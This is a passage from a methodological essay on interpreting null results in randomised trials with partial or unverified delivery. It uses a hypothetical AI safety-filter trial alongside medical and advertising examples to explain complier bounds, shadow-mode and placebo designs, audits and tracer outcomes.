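One example is a trial of MRI screening for breast cancer in 40,373 women with very dense breast tissue. Of the women invited for a scan, 41% didn't have one, and nobody in the comparison group did. The estimated effect on compliers, the women who would have a scan if invited, was a reduction of 0.42 percentage points in the cancer rate, but the bounds on the average effect across all the women ran from −0.45 to +40.2 percentage points. The upper bound assumes that every woman who declined the scan would have developed cancer if she had been scanned. For the average effect to be zero or an increase,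 screening would have to raise the cancer rate among those women to at least 2.26 times its level without screening. If screening multiplies their rate by at most 1.2, the bounds narrow to −0.45 to −0.21, so the average effect is a reduction.

The same limit is less helpful for the filter trial. If the filter raises harm on the unreached accounts by at most a factor of 1.2, its average effect lies between −8.4 and +1.2 points. Showing that it reduces harm on average would require a limit of 1.05, which is hard to defend without assuming that the filter works.

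After a null result, people may care more about whether a large benefit is still possible. This trial doesn't rule out that the filter halves harm on average across all accounts. Using the point estimate, that would require a cut of 5.75 points on the unreached accounts, which may seem implausible because it is nearly three times the estimated cut where the filter ran. But sampling error allows a cut of 6.1 points where the filter ran, and the unreached accounts would then need a cut of only 4.7 points.

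When some comparison units also get the treatment, the outcomes that always-takers would have had without it are unknown too. Locher and colleagues show this with a trial that offered people public health insurance and measured their use of health care. In the group offered insurance, 57% didn't enrol, and 13% of the comparison group got coverage in other ways. The effect on compliers was +19.3 points, but the bounds on the average effect ran from −28.8 to +41.6 points.

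The next step was to assume that never-takers differ from compliers no more with insurance than without it, and to make the matching assumption for always-takers. This narrowed the range to between 13.9 and 22.0 points. Most of that precision comes from assuming that the people whose outcomes are unknown resemble the compliers.

Jonzon and colleagues note that characteristics recorded before assignment can also narrow the range in some settings. Researchers calculate the bounds separately for each kind of unit, then average them. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) simulates a trial of 5,000 people in which this method changed a wide range that included zero into a narrow one that didn't. The paper calls its example somewhat extreme, because two recorded characteristics completely determined who failed to comply. The method doesn't narrow the range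 in the filter trial. Because there was no delivery in the comparison group, the width for each kind of account is the share of those accounts that delivery didn't reach, and these shares still average 80%.

### Modelling hidden compliance in the METRICAL trial

Sometimes researchers observe compliance in one group and use a statistical model to infer it in the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Sisti, McCreedy and Gutman, 2025) does this for METRICAL, a trial of personalised music for people with dementia. The trial covered 976 residents of 54 nursing homes, half of which received iPods loaded with music the residents had listened to as young adults. It found no significant effect on agitation. The iPods' records showed that only 71% of residents in the music homes listened at least once, and that the median listening time was 22 minutes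 a day instead of the prescribed 30.

Nobody could observe which residents of the other homes would have listened. Sisti and colleagues defined a complier as a resident who would average at least 30 minutes of listening a day if assigned to a music home. Their model sorts the homes into two hidden classes, using each home's size and the share of its residents whose behaviour staff meant to address with the music. It then estimates each resident's chance of complying from the class of home and the resident's own characteristics. It repeatedly fills in the missing compliance and outcomes at random according to these estimates, so the results reflect the uncertainty about the missing values.

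The estimated effect of assignment on agitation was +1.1 points (95% credible interval −0.6 to 2.9) on a scale that rates 29 behaviours from 1 to 7, where a positive effect means more agitation. The complier effect was +3.0 points (−1.5 to 7.3). For antipsychotic use, the effect of assignment was −2.9 percentage points (−6.1 to 0.3) and the complier effect was −7.8 (−16.9 to 0.7). All four intervals include zero, so the results were still null when the model estimated the effect on compliers.

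The complier effects are about 2.6 times the effects of assignment, roughly what dividing by a complier share of 38% would give. Sisti and colleagues acknowledge that the overall complier effect doesn't require the model of hidden classes. The model adds separate estimates for the two classes of home, which depend much more heavily on its assumptions. The complier effect on antipsychotic use was −12.1 points in one class and −3.1 in the other, but the interval for the difference runs from −28.9 to +11.3.

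The model assumes that residents in one home don't affect those in another, and that residents within a home affect each other only through shared conditions such as staffing. It also assumes particular statistical distributions. Sisti and colleagues used simulated trials to test the effect of wrong assumptions. When their outcome model left out some relationships in the data, the 95% intervals contained the true complier effect 91% of the time. None of these simulations violated the exclusion restriction, although it may be the least plausible assumption in METRICAL.

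If 71% of residents listened at least once and about 38% were compliers, about a third listened but fell short of 30 minutes a day. The model assumes that assignment had no average effect on these residents. But if 30 minutes of familiar music has an effect, 20 minutes probably does too. If the effect on them was half as large as on the compliers, the estimated complier effect on agitation falls from 3.0 to about 2.1. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, cite earlier work showing that such a yes/no cut-off tends to exaggerate the effect when the true response is gradual.

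Fitting a model like this also requires compliance data from at least one group. If nobody recorded compliance in either group, the pattern of outcomes would be the only evidence of it. A numerical outcome, such as an agitation score, might fall into two clusters, which would hint at who had the treatment. A yes/no outcome, as in the filter trial, has no such pattern.

### When assignment has an effect without delivery

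In an AI trial, assignment often comes with a message to users. Suppose the company emails the owners of all assigned accounts to say that a safety filter now checks their replies. Some feel protected and start asking riskier questions, which raises harmful exposure by 1 percentage point across the group. The filter runs on only 20% of the accounts, where it cuts exposure by 7 points. The effect of assignment is then 1 − 0.2 × 7, or −0.4 points, the same as in the original trial. Dividing by π gives −2 points, which understates the filter's 7-point reduction. If the filter had never run, the email alone would have raised exposure by 1 point, and the company might have blamed the filter.

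A sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that the notice has no effect with a range of possible effects. If the notice affects all assigned accounts equally,

effect of the filter = (effect of assignment − effect of the notice)/π

With π at 0.2 and no effect from the notice, the range for the filter's effect was −6.1 to +2.1 points. If the notice could have raised or lowered exposure by up to 0.5 points, the range widens to −8.6 to +4.6 points. The analysis can also show how large the notice's effect would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With π at 0.4, the null result rules out a halving of harm where the filter runs, unless the notice raised exposure by about 0.8 points or more.

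The company may be able to estimate the effect of the notice from accounts that the filter could never reach. Suppose 1,500 accounts in each group use an old version of the app that bypasses the filter, and the company knew this before the trial. Any difference between the two groups of old-app accounts must come from the notice or from chance. But with so few accounts, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points, too large to support a limit of 0.5. People who use an old app may also react to notices differently from other users.

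Spieker and colleagues developed another approach for a trial of text messages to people with type 2 diabetes. Some messages asked for a reply, and the researchers wanted to know how the benefit varied with the share that a person answered. A message can remind someone to take a pill even if the person never replies, so the exclusion restriction almost certainly fails. They replace it with a ratio, γ, which is the effect of assignment on people who never engage divided by its effect on people who engage fully. Then

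effect on people who engage fully = effect of assignment/(γ + (1 − γ) × average engagement)

If the filter's delivery share of 0.2 replaces average engagement, the estimate is the usual −2.0 points when γ is 0, −1.0 when γ is 0.25, and −0.4, the effect of assignment itself, when γ is 1. Each result is the combined effect of the notice and the filter on the accounts the filter reached.

Spieker and colleagues require γ to lie between 0 and 1, so assignment must affect people who never engage in the same direction as the others, and no more strongly. Under that condition, the usual division by π gives the largest effect consistent with the data, so it is a cautious way to read a null result. The condition fails if a notice makes users reckless. In the example, the notice and the filter together changed exposure on the reached accounts by −6 points, far outside the range from −2.0 to −0.4.

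## Whether a null counts against the measure or against its delivery

The filter trial's null result is consistent with both a useless filter and a useful filter that rarely ran. Better assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects, but the company still has to judge which explanation is more likely and whether the difference matters for its decision.

### Failure of the idea and failure of implementation

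Researchers who evaluate health and social programmes distinguish two reasons for a null. In a failure of the idea, people got the programme as planned and it didn't help them. In a failure of implementation, people didn't get the programme, or got something too far from the plan, so the trial never tested the idea. (Failure of the idea also goes by "intervention failure" or, as in *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial*, "theory failure".)

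Evaluators use "type III error" to mean blaming the idea when the implementation was at fault. The name follows type I error (a false alarm) and type II error (a missed effect). Usage varies. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) applies the term to the failed implementation itself, while Mitroff and Bonoma use "error of the third kind" for running the wrong experiment. A larger sample makes a type II error less likely but can make a type III error more tempting, because a narrow interval around a diluted effect looks like strong evidence against the idea.

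The classic example is Dobson and Cook's 1980 study of a programme for ex-offenders. As Hasson recounts, only one participant in twenty received the programme the study described. If the other nineteen got nothing useful, a benefit of 20 percentage points would have shown up as an average benefit of 1 point.

Even good records may not show whether the measure or its delivery failed. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result of the 3D multimorbidity trial* (Mann, Shaw and colleagues, 2019) examined a British trial of a new way to organise care for 1,546 patients with at least three long-term conditions. General practices were supposed to give each patient two comprehensive reviews, but only 49% of patients had both, and another 30% had part of what the plan required. The trial found no effect on quality of life.

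The reviews that did take place contained more than 90% of the intended components. But observers saw some nurses treat the questions as a tick-box exercise, and most of the health plans consisted of the doctor's suggestions rather than the patient's goals. Some of the causes were bad luck, such as staff leaving, but others came from the design. Many clinicians saw little value in a second full review within a year, and some said the training hadn't taught them how to plan with patients. Mann and colleagues concluded that both the idea and its implementation had failed, and that faults in the idea had made it hard to implement.

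Before seeing the results, Mann and colleagues predicted that patients' experience of care would improve but their quality of life wouldn't. They take the success of both predictions as support for their analysis. But the second prediction would have come true whether the measure or its delivery had failed, so it does little to support how they divide the blame between the two.

A filter that crashes in long conversations raises the same difficulty. If a faulty server causes the crashes, repairing it would allow a fair test of the idea. If the filter is too slow for long conversations because it has to reread everything before each reply, the idea is partly responsible for the missed delivery. Mann and colleagues recommend asking which causes of poor implementation someone could change. The company can ask this about its filter without first determining which failure occurred.

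### How far a null should shift belief

Suppose an observer gives even odds that the filter works. If it works and runs, the trial has an 80% chance of a significant result. If it doesn't work or doesn't run, the chance is 5%. The filter runs on all assigned accounts or on none, with a 50% chance of each, whether or not it works. In 4,000 such trials, the expected results are:

| | Trials | Null results |
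| --- | --- | --- |
| Works and ran | 1,000 | 200 |
| Works but didn't run | 1,000 | 950 |
| Doesn't work, and ran | 1,000 | 950 |
| Doesn't work, and didn't run | 1,000 | 950 |

The filter works in 1,150 of the 3,050 trials with a null result, so the observer should lower the probability that it works from 50% to 38%. The observer should also raise the probability that the filter didn't run from 50% to 62%, because it didn't run in 1,900 of the 3,050.

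The null lowers the probability of only one of the four combinations, a working filter that ran, from 25% to 7%. The other three rise to 31% each, so the observer needs other evidence to choose among them. Proof that the filter ran would lower the probability that it works to 17%, and proof that it didn't run would return that probability to 50%.

The starting belief about delivery therefore makes a large difference:

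| Chance of delivery, before the trial | Belief that the filter works, after a null | Belief that it didn't run, after a null |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 95% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 20% | 46% | 87% |

Delivery is usually partial. If we knew the filter ran on exactly half of the assigned accounts, the trial's power would drop from 80% to about 29%, and a null result would leave a 43% probability that the filter works.

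Repeating the trial helps only if delivery can turn out differently the next time. If each trial has its own 50% chance of delivery, five nulls in a row reduce the probability that the filter works to about 8%. But if there is a 50% chance that a single hidden fault blocks delivery in every trial, no number of nulls can reduce that probability below a third. A company that reruns a trial on the same untested software may therefore learn very little.

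### The argument that only the effect of assignment matters

The company might answer that it doesn't need to know why the filter achieved nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. The decision is whether to adopt the filter as the company would really run it, crashes included.
2. After adoption, delivery will be about as good as it was in the trial.
3. Randomisation gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment, even if nobody recorded delivery.
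4. A null therefore counts against adoption, whichever failure caused it.

This is a good argument when its premises hold. A filter that never runs prevents no harm, even if it would prevent a great deal when running.

The first premise fits some decisions better than others. *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) distinguishes pragmatic trials, which inform a choice between treatments as people would use them, from explanatory trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works. Merrick Zwarenstein retells the paper's main example in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*. Researchers want to know whether 30 days of chemotherapy before radiotherapy works better than radiotherapy alone. In an explanatory trial, the comparison patients also wait 30 days, so that only the chemotherapy differs.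 In a pragmatic trial, the comparison patients start radiotherapy at once, as they would in ordinary care.

The company's decision about its own product calls for a pragmatic trial. A regulator deciding whether to require filters everywhere, or a researcher deciding whether to give up on them, has a question closer to the explanatory one, since other companies may run their filters more reliably. For both, a null caused by filter crashes at one company is poor evidence against filters.

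In explanatory trials, researchers supervise treatment closely and try to make the groups as different as possible. Zwarenstein argues that this lets them attribute a null to the treatment itself with more confidence. But the trial must also be large enough to detect an effect. He compares two 1986 trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, in people who had just had a heart attack. The more pragmatic trial enrolled 11,806 patients and found that the drug cut deaths from 13% to 10.7%. The more explanatory trial had about 1,700 patients and found no significant effect on deaths. With the larger trial's death rates, a trial of 1,700 would have had only about a 31% chance of detecting the benefit.

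Drug regulators have moved away from treating the effect of assignment as the default target. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, tells researchers to define the effect they want to estimate, the estimand, before they design the trial. Under its "treatment policy" strategy, a patient's outcome counts whether or not the patient stopped the treatment, which gives the effect of assignment. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, the target is what would have happened in a different situation, such as one where no extra medication was available. ICH questions whether the effect of assignment is always the most relevant to a decision.

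However, the guideline warns that the effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" isn't well defined until researchers explain how they would have continued. The effect of the filter "if it had run everywhere" is vague in the same way. The company might make it run everywhere by repairing the software, buying faster servers or limiting the length of conversations, and each change could have its own effect on harm.

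The company can estimate the effect of assignment without observing delivery or knowing what went wrong. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a set of queries about the guideline, reports a view that the treatment policy strategy can accommodate events that researchers didn't list or don't know about, whereas the other strategies require them to specify the events. To estimate what would have happened without a fault, the company would first have to identify the fault.

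### Whether delivery will be the same after adoption

The second premise, that future delivery will resemble delivery in the trial, is the weakest when nobody can verify delivery. The company can't compare the two if it knows neither.

The trial itself may have caused the delivery problem. The British practices had to run the new reviews for a few patients alongside ordinary care for everyone else, and Mann and colleagues think this led to confusion and duplication. They suggest that adoption across whole practices, over a longer period, would be a fairer test. A software trial can have the same fault if the switch that separates assigned from comparison accounts breaks the filter. That fault would disappear once the filter ran for everyone, because the company would no longer need the switch.

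Delivery can also get worse after a trial. Engineers who watched the trial closely may move to other work once the measure launches, or a filter that works for 10,000 accounts may fail for ten million.

Suppose that π was 0.2 in the trial and would be 0.9 after a repair. If the filter affects the newly reached accounts as it affects the others, its effect across all accounts would be 4.5 times the effect of assignment in the trial. The estimate would change from −0.4 to −1.8 points, with an interval from about −5.5 to +1.9. The null result, which seemed to rule out any large benefit from adopting the filter, would no longer do so.

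Users also change with practice. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people mistake how well users perform with an AI system now for how well they would perform after years of practice. That remark concerned trials of AI access, where a null result may look reassuring about misuse. Practice could strengthen or weaken the effect of a safety measure, since users may learn to understand a warning or to ignore it.

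### When a null is a reason not to adopt

The third premise holds if accounts don't affect one another and the trial records everyone's outcome. But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and deciding against adoption also requires comparing the measure's benefit with its cost. If only a cut of at least 1.5 percentage points would justify the computing cost, the filter trial's null counts against adopting the filter as it ran. If the filter were free, the same result would slightly favour adoption, because the accounts assigned to it did better.

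Schwartz and Lellouch proposed a rule for such cases. If two treatments are equally good, choosing either does no harm, so the error to avoid is choosing the worse one. By this rule, a company should adopt a free filter after an estimate of −0.4 points, though filters are seldom free. If the filter really raised harmful exposure by 1 point, chance would make it look better than no filter only about 1% of the time. Zwarenstein notes that trial researchers don't seem to have taken up this approach, perhaps because drug companies have to show that their product is superior.

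A sufficiently precise null can therefore justify leaving out the filter as the company now runs it, but it does not show that filters in general are a bad idea.

### The excuse that explains every failure

If a null counts against a measure only after someone proves delivery, supporters can blame every failure on delivery. People who evaluate social programmes have argued about this for decades. The sociologist Peter Rossi's "iron law", from *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, holds that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* counters that the less deliberately a programme is implemented, the more likely it is to have no impact. It adds that only a small share of published evaluations cover even the basics of implementation.

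Some evidence supports the reply. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* cites a parent-training programme that improved parenting much more where staff followed the plan closely. But staff and families in those places may have differed in other ways, just as the men who took their placebo capsules faithfully differed from those who didn't. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* cites a review of ten trials of large American federal programmes, nine of which found weak or no positive effects. The article's author, who runs a laboratory that tries to improve implementation, accepts that poor implementation could explain such results, but finds it striking how often even exemplary programmes have no effect or a harmful one.

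The belief calculation shows why the two camps can read the same null so differently. Suppose both give delivery a 50% chance, but a supporter is 90% sure that the filter works and a sceptic only 10% sure. After the null, the supporter is still 84% sure that it works, and now thinks there is a 78% chance that it didn't run. The sceptic is 6% sure that it works, and thinks there is a 52% chance that it didn't run. Neither has reasoned badly, but the supporter's 78% rests on a strong belief in the filter rather than on evidence about the servers, and the supporter may mistake it for a finding.

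It can be fair to question delivery only after a null. If delivery and non-delivery are equally likely beforehand, a significant result lowers the probability of non-delivery to about 11%, because a trial seldom produces one when the filter isn't running. A null raises it to 62%, which is enough to justify checking the servers but not to report that they failed.

Researchers can usually find several explanations for a null result once they know it. *Cluster randomised controlled trial of a theory-based multiple behaviour change intervention*, a report on a diabetes-care trial, considers whether the theory was wrong, whether the techniques were ineffective and whether staff got too little training. Too little training is plausible, since one 90-minute session covered six clinical tasks. But the researchers knew the session's length before the trial began and could have said then whether they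 thought it was enough.

Even a proven excuse has limited value. Proof that the filter never ran cancels the evidence against it but adds none in its favour.

### Fixing the criterion for delivery in advance

The usual remedy is to define delivery before anyone sees the outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the freedom to choose an analysis afterwards as a threat to a trial's conclusions, and delivery can be defined in many ways. If the filter checked 70% of replies in the assigned group and the result was null, a supporter can say that the filter needed to check 90%, and an opponent can say that 50% was enough.

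Setting the criterion in advance isn't enough, because the criterion can be unreasonable. If the company demands that the filter check 99.9% of replies, it can blame almost any null on delivery. A better criterion is based on the effect being tested. With a minimum detectable effect of 1.2 points, the filter trial can reliably detect a halving of harm only if π is at least 0.24. The company could state in advance that a null will count against a halving of harm if π is at least that high, and that otherwise the trial hasn't tested the claim.

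*Identification of Implementation Strategies Used for the Circle of Security-Virginia Family Model Intervention* argues that it is better to write down afterwards how a programme should have run than never to do so. That is right if the purpose is to improve the programme. For interpreting a null, it matters more whether the people judging delivery know the outcome than when the description was written. Mann and colleagues collected and analysed all their evidence on implementation without knowing the trial's results. Physical evidence can also be convincing after a null, as stored blood samples were in the HIV prevention trials, because wanting to explain the result cannot change what the samples contain.

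No list made in advance will cover every fault. A criterion based only on whether the filter ran would miss a change to the comparison group's chatbot, which is the kind of problem at the centre of the Facebook dispute. People should be able to raise an unforeseen fault later if others can check it, but the remedy is to run another trial. If nobody can observe delivery, a criterion fixed in advance is useless because nobody can tell whether the trial met it.

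### How much a provider's word is worth

Often the only evidence that the measure was delivered is a statement from the company responsible for delivering it. The value of that statement depends on how likely the company would be to make it if the measure had not been delivered.

Suppose the company sells the filter and, after the null, reports that the filter didn't run. Assume it would always report a real failure, but would also report one in 80% of the cases where the filter had run. The probability of non-delivery is 62% after the null, and the company's report raises it only to 67%. The same report from an auditor who would wrongly report a failure in just 5% of the cases where the filter had run would raise it from 62% to 97%.

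A company can also have the opposite interest. If it opposes a rule that would force it to add a filter, it gains when a null counts against filters, so it has a reason to insist that the filter ran perfectly. With the same 80% chance of a false statement, its assurance would lower the probability of non-delivery only from 62% to 57%. A statement against the company's interest deserves more weight, for example if a company that opposes the rule admits that its filter kept crashing. A company's own interests can conflict, though, because a seller that blames delivery for a null also admits to selling unreliable software.

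A company's account of delivery is also more credible if it is given before the results are known, when the company can't be sure which account will help it. If the company put the chance of full delivery at 95% before the trial, a null by itself raises the probability of non-delivery only from 5% to 8%. The company would need new evidence to claim afterwards that the filter probably never ran, and it should have to explain its earlier confidence.

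Researchers who rely on a developer for access may find it hard to demand that evidence. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that contracts can protect the right to publish results. But researchers who depend more on the developer may be less able to negotiate such terms and slower to challenge its account of delivery.

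## Trial designs that make a null result informative

Researchers can rely less on a company's word about delivery when the trial itself produces evidence of it. In the filter trial, nobody knows which comparison accounts the filter would have reached, and nobody outside the company knows which assigned accounts it did reach. Researchers can collect both kinds of information if they plan for it before the trial starts, though every method has drawbacks and misses some kinds of failure.

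### Running the filter in both groups

In shadow mode, a safeguard runs in both groups but acts in only one. The filter would check every reply and record which ones it would rewrite, but only users in the assigned group would see the rewrites. If the filter crashes on some kinds of account, it crashes on them in both groups. Researchers can then compare the accounts it reached in the assigned group with those it would have reached in the comparison group, which gives the complier effect without dividing by π.

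The placebo design comes from experiments on voter turnout, in which canvassers knock on doors and many people don't answer. Canvassers also visit the comparison households, but with an unrelated message, so researchers can compare the people who opened the door in each group. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, analyses this design alongside two others. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, used a placebo in a door-to-door canvassing experiment.

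Nickerson's formula for the variance of the complier effect shows how much this helps:

variance = σ²/(π² × N × T(1 − T))

where σ² is the variance of the outcome, N the total number of units and T the share assigned to treatment. With equal groups, T(1 − T) is 1/4, so the variance is 4σ²/(π²N). In shadow mode, only πN accounts enter the comparison, and the delivery contrast among them is 1. The variance is then 4σ²/(πN), which is smaller by a factor of 1/π.

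At π = 0.2 the variance falls fivefold, and the standard error for the filter's effect falls from 2.1 percentage points to about 0.9. Suppose 8% of the 2,000 accounts the filter reached saw a harmful reply, against 10% of the 2,000 control accounts it would have reached. The 95% interval then runs from −3.8 to −0.2 points, instead of −6.1 to +2.1. The result is no longer null because the analysis leaves out 16,000 accounts that the filter could not affect, which only added noise.

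The factor of 1/π applies when outcomes vary as much among reached accounts as among unreached ones. If the filter mostly reaches light users, whose outcomes vary less because they seldom see harm, the gain is larger.

A placebo uses resources that could have gone to treatment. If canvassers can visit M households and there is no placebo, they can spend every visit on the treatment group and leave an equally large comparison group unvisited. The variance of the estimate is then 2σ²/(π²M). With a placebo, half the visits go to the comparison group and the variance is 4σ²/(πM), so the placebo design is more precise only when π is below 0.5. The same holds for a filter if the available compute limits the size of the trial.

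### Ghost ads

Online advertisers have the same problem as canvassers, because most people who could see an ad never do. One solution was to show the control group a charity ad as a placebo. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern advertising platforms. The platform learns who clicks on each ad, so it shows a shoe ad to people who like shoes and a sea turtle charity's ad to people who like turtles, and the two groups are no longer comparable.

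With ghost ads, the platform shows the control group whatever it would normally show and records each occasion on which the shoe ad would have appeared. But website owners can reject an ad after the platform has chosen it, and the platform can't tell which ghost ads they would have rejected. Johnson and colleagues therefore had the platform predict, for users in both groups, whether the ad would appear. Their estimate is

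effect = difference in outcome among predicted users / share of predicted users in the treatment group who saw the ad

In a trial for an online retailer, that share was 99.9%. The prediction missed 3.2% of the users who saw the ad, but those users saw only 1.5 ads on average, compared with 20.2 for the predicted users. An analyst must use the prediction in both groups, because comparing people who actually saw the ad with people predicted to see it would bring back selection bias whenever the prediction was wrong.

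The design also lets researchers check that the treatment and control groups are comparable. The platform assigned 70% of users to treatment, and 70.06% of the 566,377 predicted users were in the treatment group. The groups also had similar purchases before the campaign. The ads raised visits to the retailer's website by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%. For the outcomes that Johnson and colleagues measured, the variance of the ordinary estimate of the effect of assignment was 5.9 to 16.4 times larger than the variance of the estimate from this design.

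Only the first predicted ad is fully comparable between the groups, because someone who sees the ad and visits the shop may then get more ads, unlike their counterpart in the control group. The filter would cause the same problem, since a user who gets a rewritten reply may change the subject and give the filter less to rewrite later. Researchers should therefore select accounts by the first reply that the filter would rewrite and count outcomes from then on. They should not compare accounts with the same number of rewrites.

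In the filter trial, shadow mode also sends replies in both groups through the same slow server, so the delay no longer violates the exclusion restriction. But the company has to let through replies that its own filter has flagged as harmful, which an ethics board may refuse to allow. The engineering is also difficult. Google's system took three years to build, and engineers had to keep monitoring it because any difference in how the software treats the two groups can bias the result.

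A shadow log records which replies the filter flagged, and the company still controls that log. If the software that replaces flagged replies is broken, users in both groups see the original replies, but the log shows no fault.

Shadow mode also doesn't work when users decide how much of a measure they get. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in English schools of an AI tutor, not a safety measure. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one, and those assigned the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48). Pupils who answered more of the tutor's questions did better, but nobody could tell which comparison pupils would have answered as many with the tutor. Harrison and colleagues therefore don't present the results for heavy users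 as complier effects. A placebo version of the platform, with the same questions but no AI feedback, might have identified similar pupils in the comparison group, provided the feedback didn't change how many questions pupils answered.

### Turning missed deliveries into a smaller trial

Nickerson's other two designs help when delivery fails because time, staff or computing power runs short. In the rolling design, researchers put all units in random order and treat them in that order until the resources run out. The units they don't reach become part of the comparison group.

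Suppose the company plans to install the filter on 10,000 of 20,000 accounts but installs it on only 2,000. In the ordinary trial, π is 0.2 and the standard error of the filter's estimated effect is 2.1 points. In the rolling design, the trial compares 2,000 filtered accounts with 18,000 unfiltered ones, so π is 1 and the standard error is about 0.7 points.

Nickerson notes that few settings allow a fully random order. In the matched design, researchers instead form groups of similar units and randomise within each group. If the company divides the accounts into 100 batches of 200 but installs the filter in only 20, the analysis drops the other 80 batches, including their comparison accounts. That leaves 2,000 accounts in each arm, as in shadow mode.

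Both designs work only if the shortage is unrelated to how an individual account would fare. They don't help with a filter that crashes in long conversations. Somebody also has to verify where the installation stopped. If the company claims to have reached account 10,000 but stopped at 2,000, the analysis is no better than before.

By the same formula, doubling the number of accounts improves precision only if π stays above 71% of its former value, since 0.71² is about one half. A company that can deliver the treatment to 90% of a small group but only 50% of a group twice as large should therefore run the smaller trial.

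Companies often release products in stages. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers this an underused opportunity, because coordinating staged releases with academics adds little cost. If the company randomises the order of release, the release becomes a rolling trial. Once everyone has the measure, though, no comparison group remains, so the trial can't estimate long-term effects.

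### Auditing a random subsample

An auditor can estimate π from a random sample of the assigned accounts. If the filter ran on 100 of 500 sampled accounts, the estimated delivery share is 20%, with a 97.5% interval from about 16% to 24%.

As in the example with 200 test accounts, the analyst takes the 97.5% interval for the effect of assignment, −1.3 to +0.5 points, and divides both ends by the lowest plausible delivery share, 0.16. This gives a range of −8.4 to +3.4 points for the complier effect, so the null result can't rule out that the filter halves harm where it runs. If the auditor had found the filter on 300 of the 500 accounts, the lowest plausible share would have been 0.55, and the range would have been −2.4 to +1.0 points.

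The auditor also has to check the comparison group. If the auditor finds the filter on none of 500 comparison accounts, up to about 0.7% of the group could still have it, which is too few to make much difference here.

The company must not know in advance which accounts the auditor will check. If it knew, it could run the filter on only those 500 assigned accounts, and the audit would find 100% delivery when the true share is 5%. The null result would then seem to rule out any reduction of more than about 1.3 points where the filter runs, although it is compatible with the filter preventing all harm. The audit could overstate delivery even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone, because engineers may repair problems faster on accounts they know an auditor is watching.

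One way to prevent this is for the company to give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its records for all accounts every day. At the end of the trial, the auditor draws the 500 accounts and asks for their full records. The company can't alter those records without changing the fingerprints, and it couldn't have singled out the accounts earlier because nobody had chosen them yet. The fingerprints show only that the records haven't changed since the company submitted the fingerprints, so the auditor still needs to check that the records match what users received, for instance with test accounts that look like ordinary ones.

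The audit takes staff time and requires access to private conversations, so either users must consent or the auditor must see only limited extracts. It also doesn't show whether users read what they received. Researchers should use it to estimate π but not to compare harm between audited accounts with and without the filter, because that comparison would bring back the selection problem of an as-treated analysis.

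### Positive controls and tracer outcomes

Researchers can also check whether a trial is able to detect an effect by adding a positive control group, which gets a treatment already known to work. If that group shows no effect either, something is wrong with delivery or with the measurement of the outcome. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one assay sensitivity. For this reason, ICH's E10 guideline on the choice of control groups discusses trials that include a placebo, a proven drug and the new drug.

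In the filter trial, the positive control could be a blunt filter that withholds every reply on a list of sensitive topics. Suppose earlier tests, in which delivery was certain, showed that it cuts the share of accounts that see harm from 10% to 1%. If the company assigns it to another 10,000 accounts and the share falls only from 10% to 8.2%, the blunt filter probably reached about a fifth of them (1.8/9). The 95% interval for the reduction is 1.0 to 2.6 points, which means the filter reached between 11% and 29% of the accounts.

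This estimate of π requires no delivery records, but it assumes that the blunt filter works as well on these accounts as it did in the earlier tests. The blunt filter also has to use the same servers and switch as the filter under test. Even then, it might work in long conversations that make the filter under test crash, and its success would wrongly suggest that both filters were running. The design also gives users in the positive control group a chatbot that refuses many harmless requests.

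A tracer outcome is an outcome that must change if the treatment was delivered, whether or not the measure achieves its purpose. For example, a safety filter could replace the word "large" with "big" in every reply it handles. If "large" is as common in the assigned group's replies as in the comparison group's, the filter didn't run. If it is 20% less common in the assigned group's, and replies to heavy and light users normally contain it equally often, the filter handled about a fifth of the replies.

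A tracer also helps an auditor tell whether the filter ran. The filter finds nothing to rewrite on most accounts, so without a tracer their stored replies look the same either way. But researchers have to put the tracer at the right point in the software. If the switch that turns on the filter makes the word change, the tracer will appear even when the filter crashes afterwards. A tracer can also reveal to users or engineers which accounts are in which group.

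In the warning-label trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, ratings of moral trust in the chatbot worked as a tracer. A tracer based on users' reactions can show that users received the treatment as well as that it was delivered. However, it is less certain to change than a tracer word in a reply, because a user can read a warning and disagree with it.

### Encouragement at several strengths

If users decide whether to turn on a safety measure, such as a filter, researchers can randomly vary how strongly they encourage it. For example, they might leave one group alone, email a second, email a third and also show it a reminder in the app, and turn the filter on for a fourth unless the user objects. The filter might then run on 0%, 10%, 30% and 80% of accounts in the four groups.

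Suppose a safety measure reduces harm by 5 points wherever it runs, and three forms of encouragement lead to delivery rates of 10%, 30% and 80%. The three groups should then show reductions of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 points. If the reductions are instead 1, 2 and 4.5 points, a line through them has the same slope but shows a reduction of 0.5 points at zero delivery. That suggests the encouragement itself prevents half a point of harm, perhaps because the message makes people more careful. A trial with a single form of encouragement could not separate this effect from the measure's.

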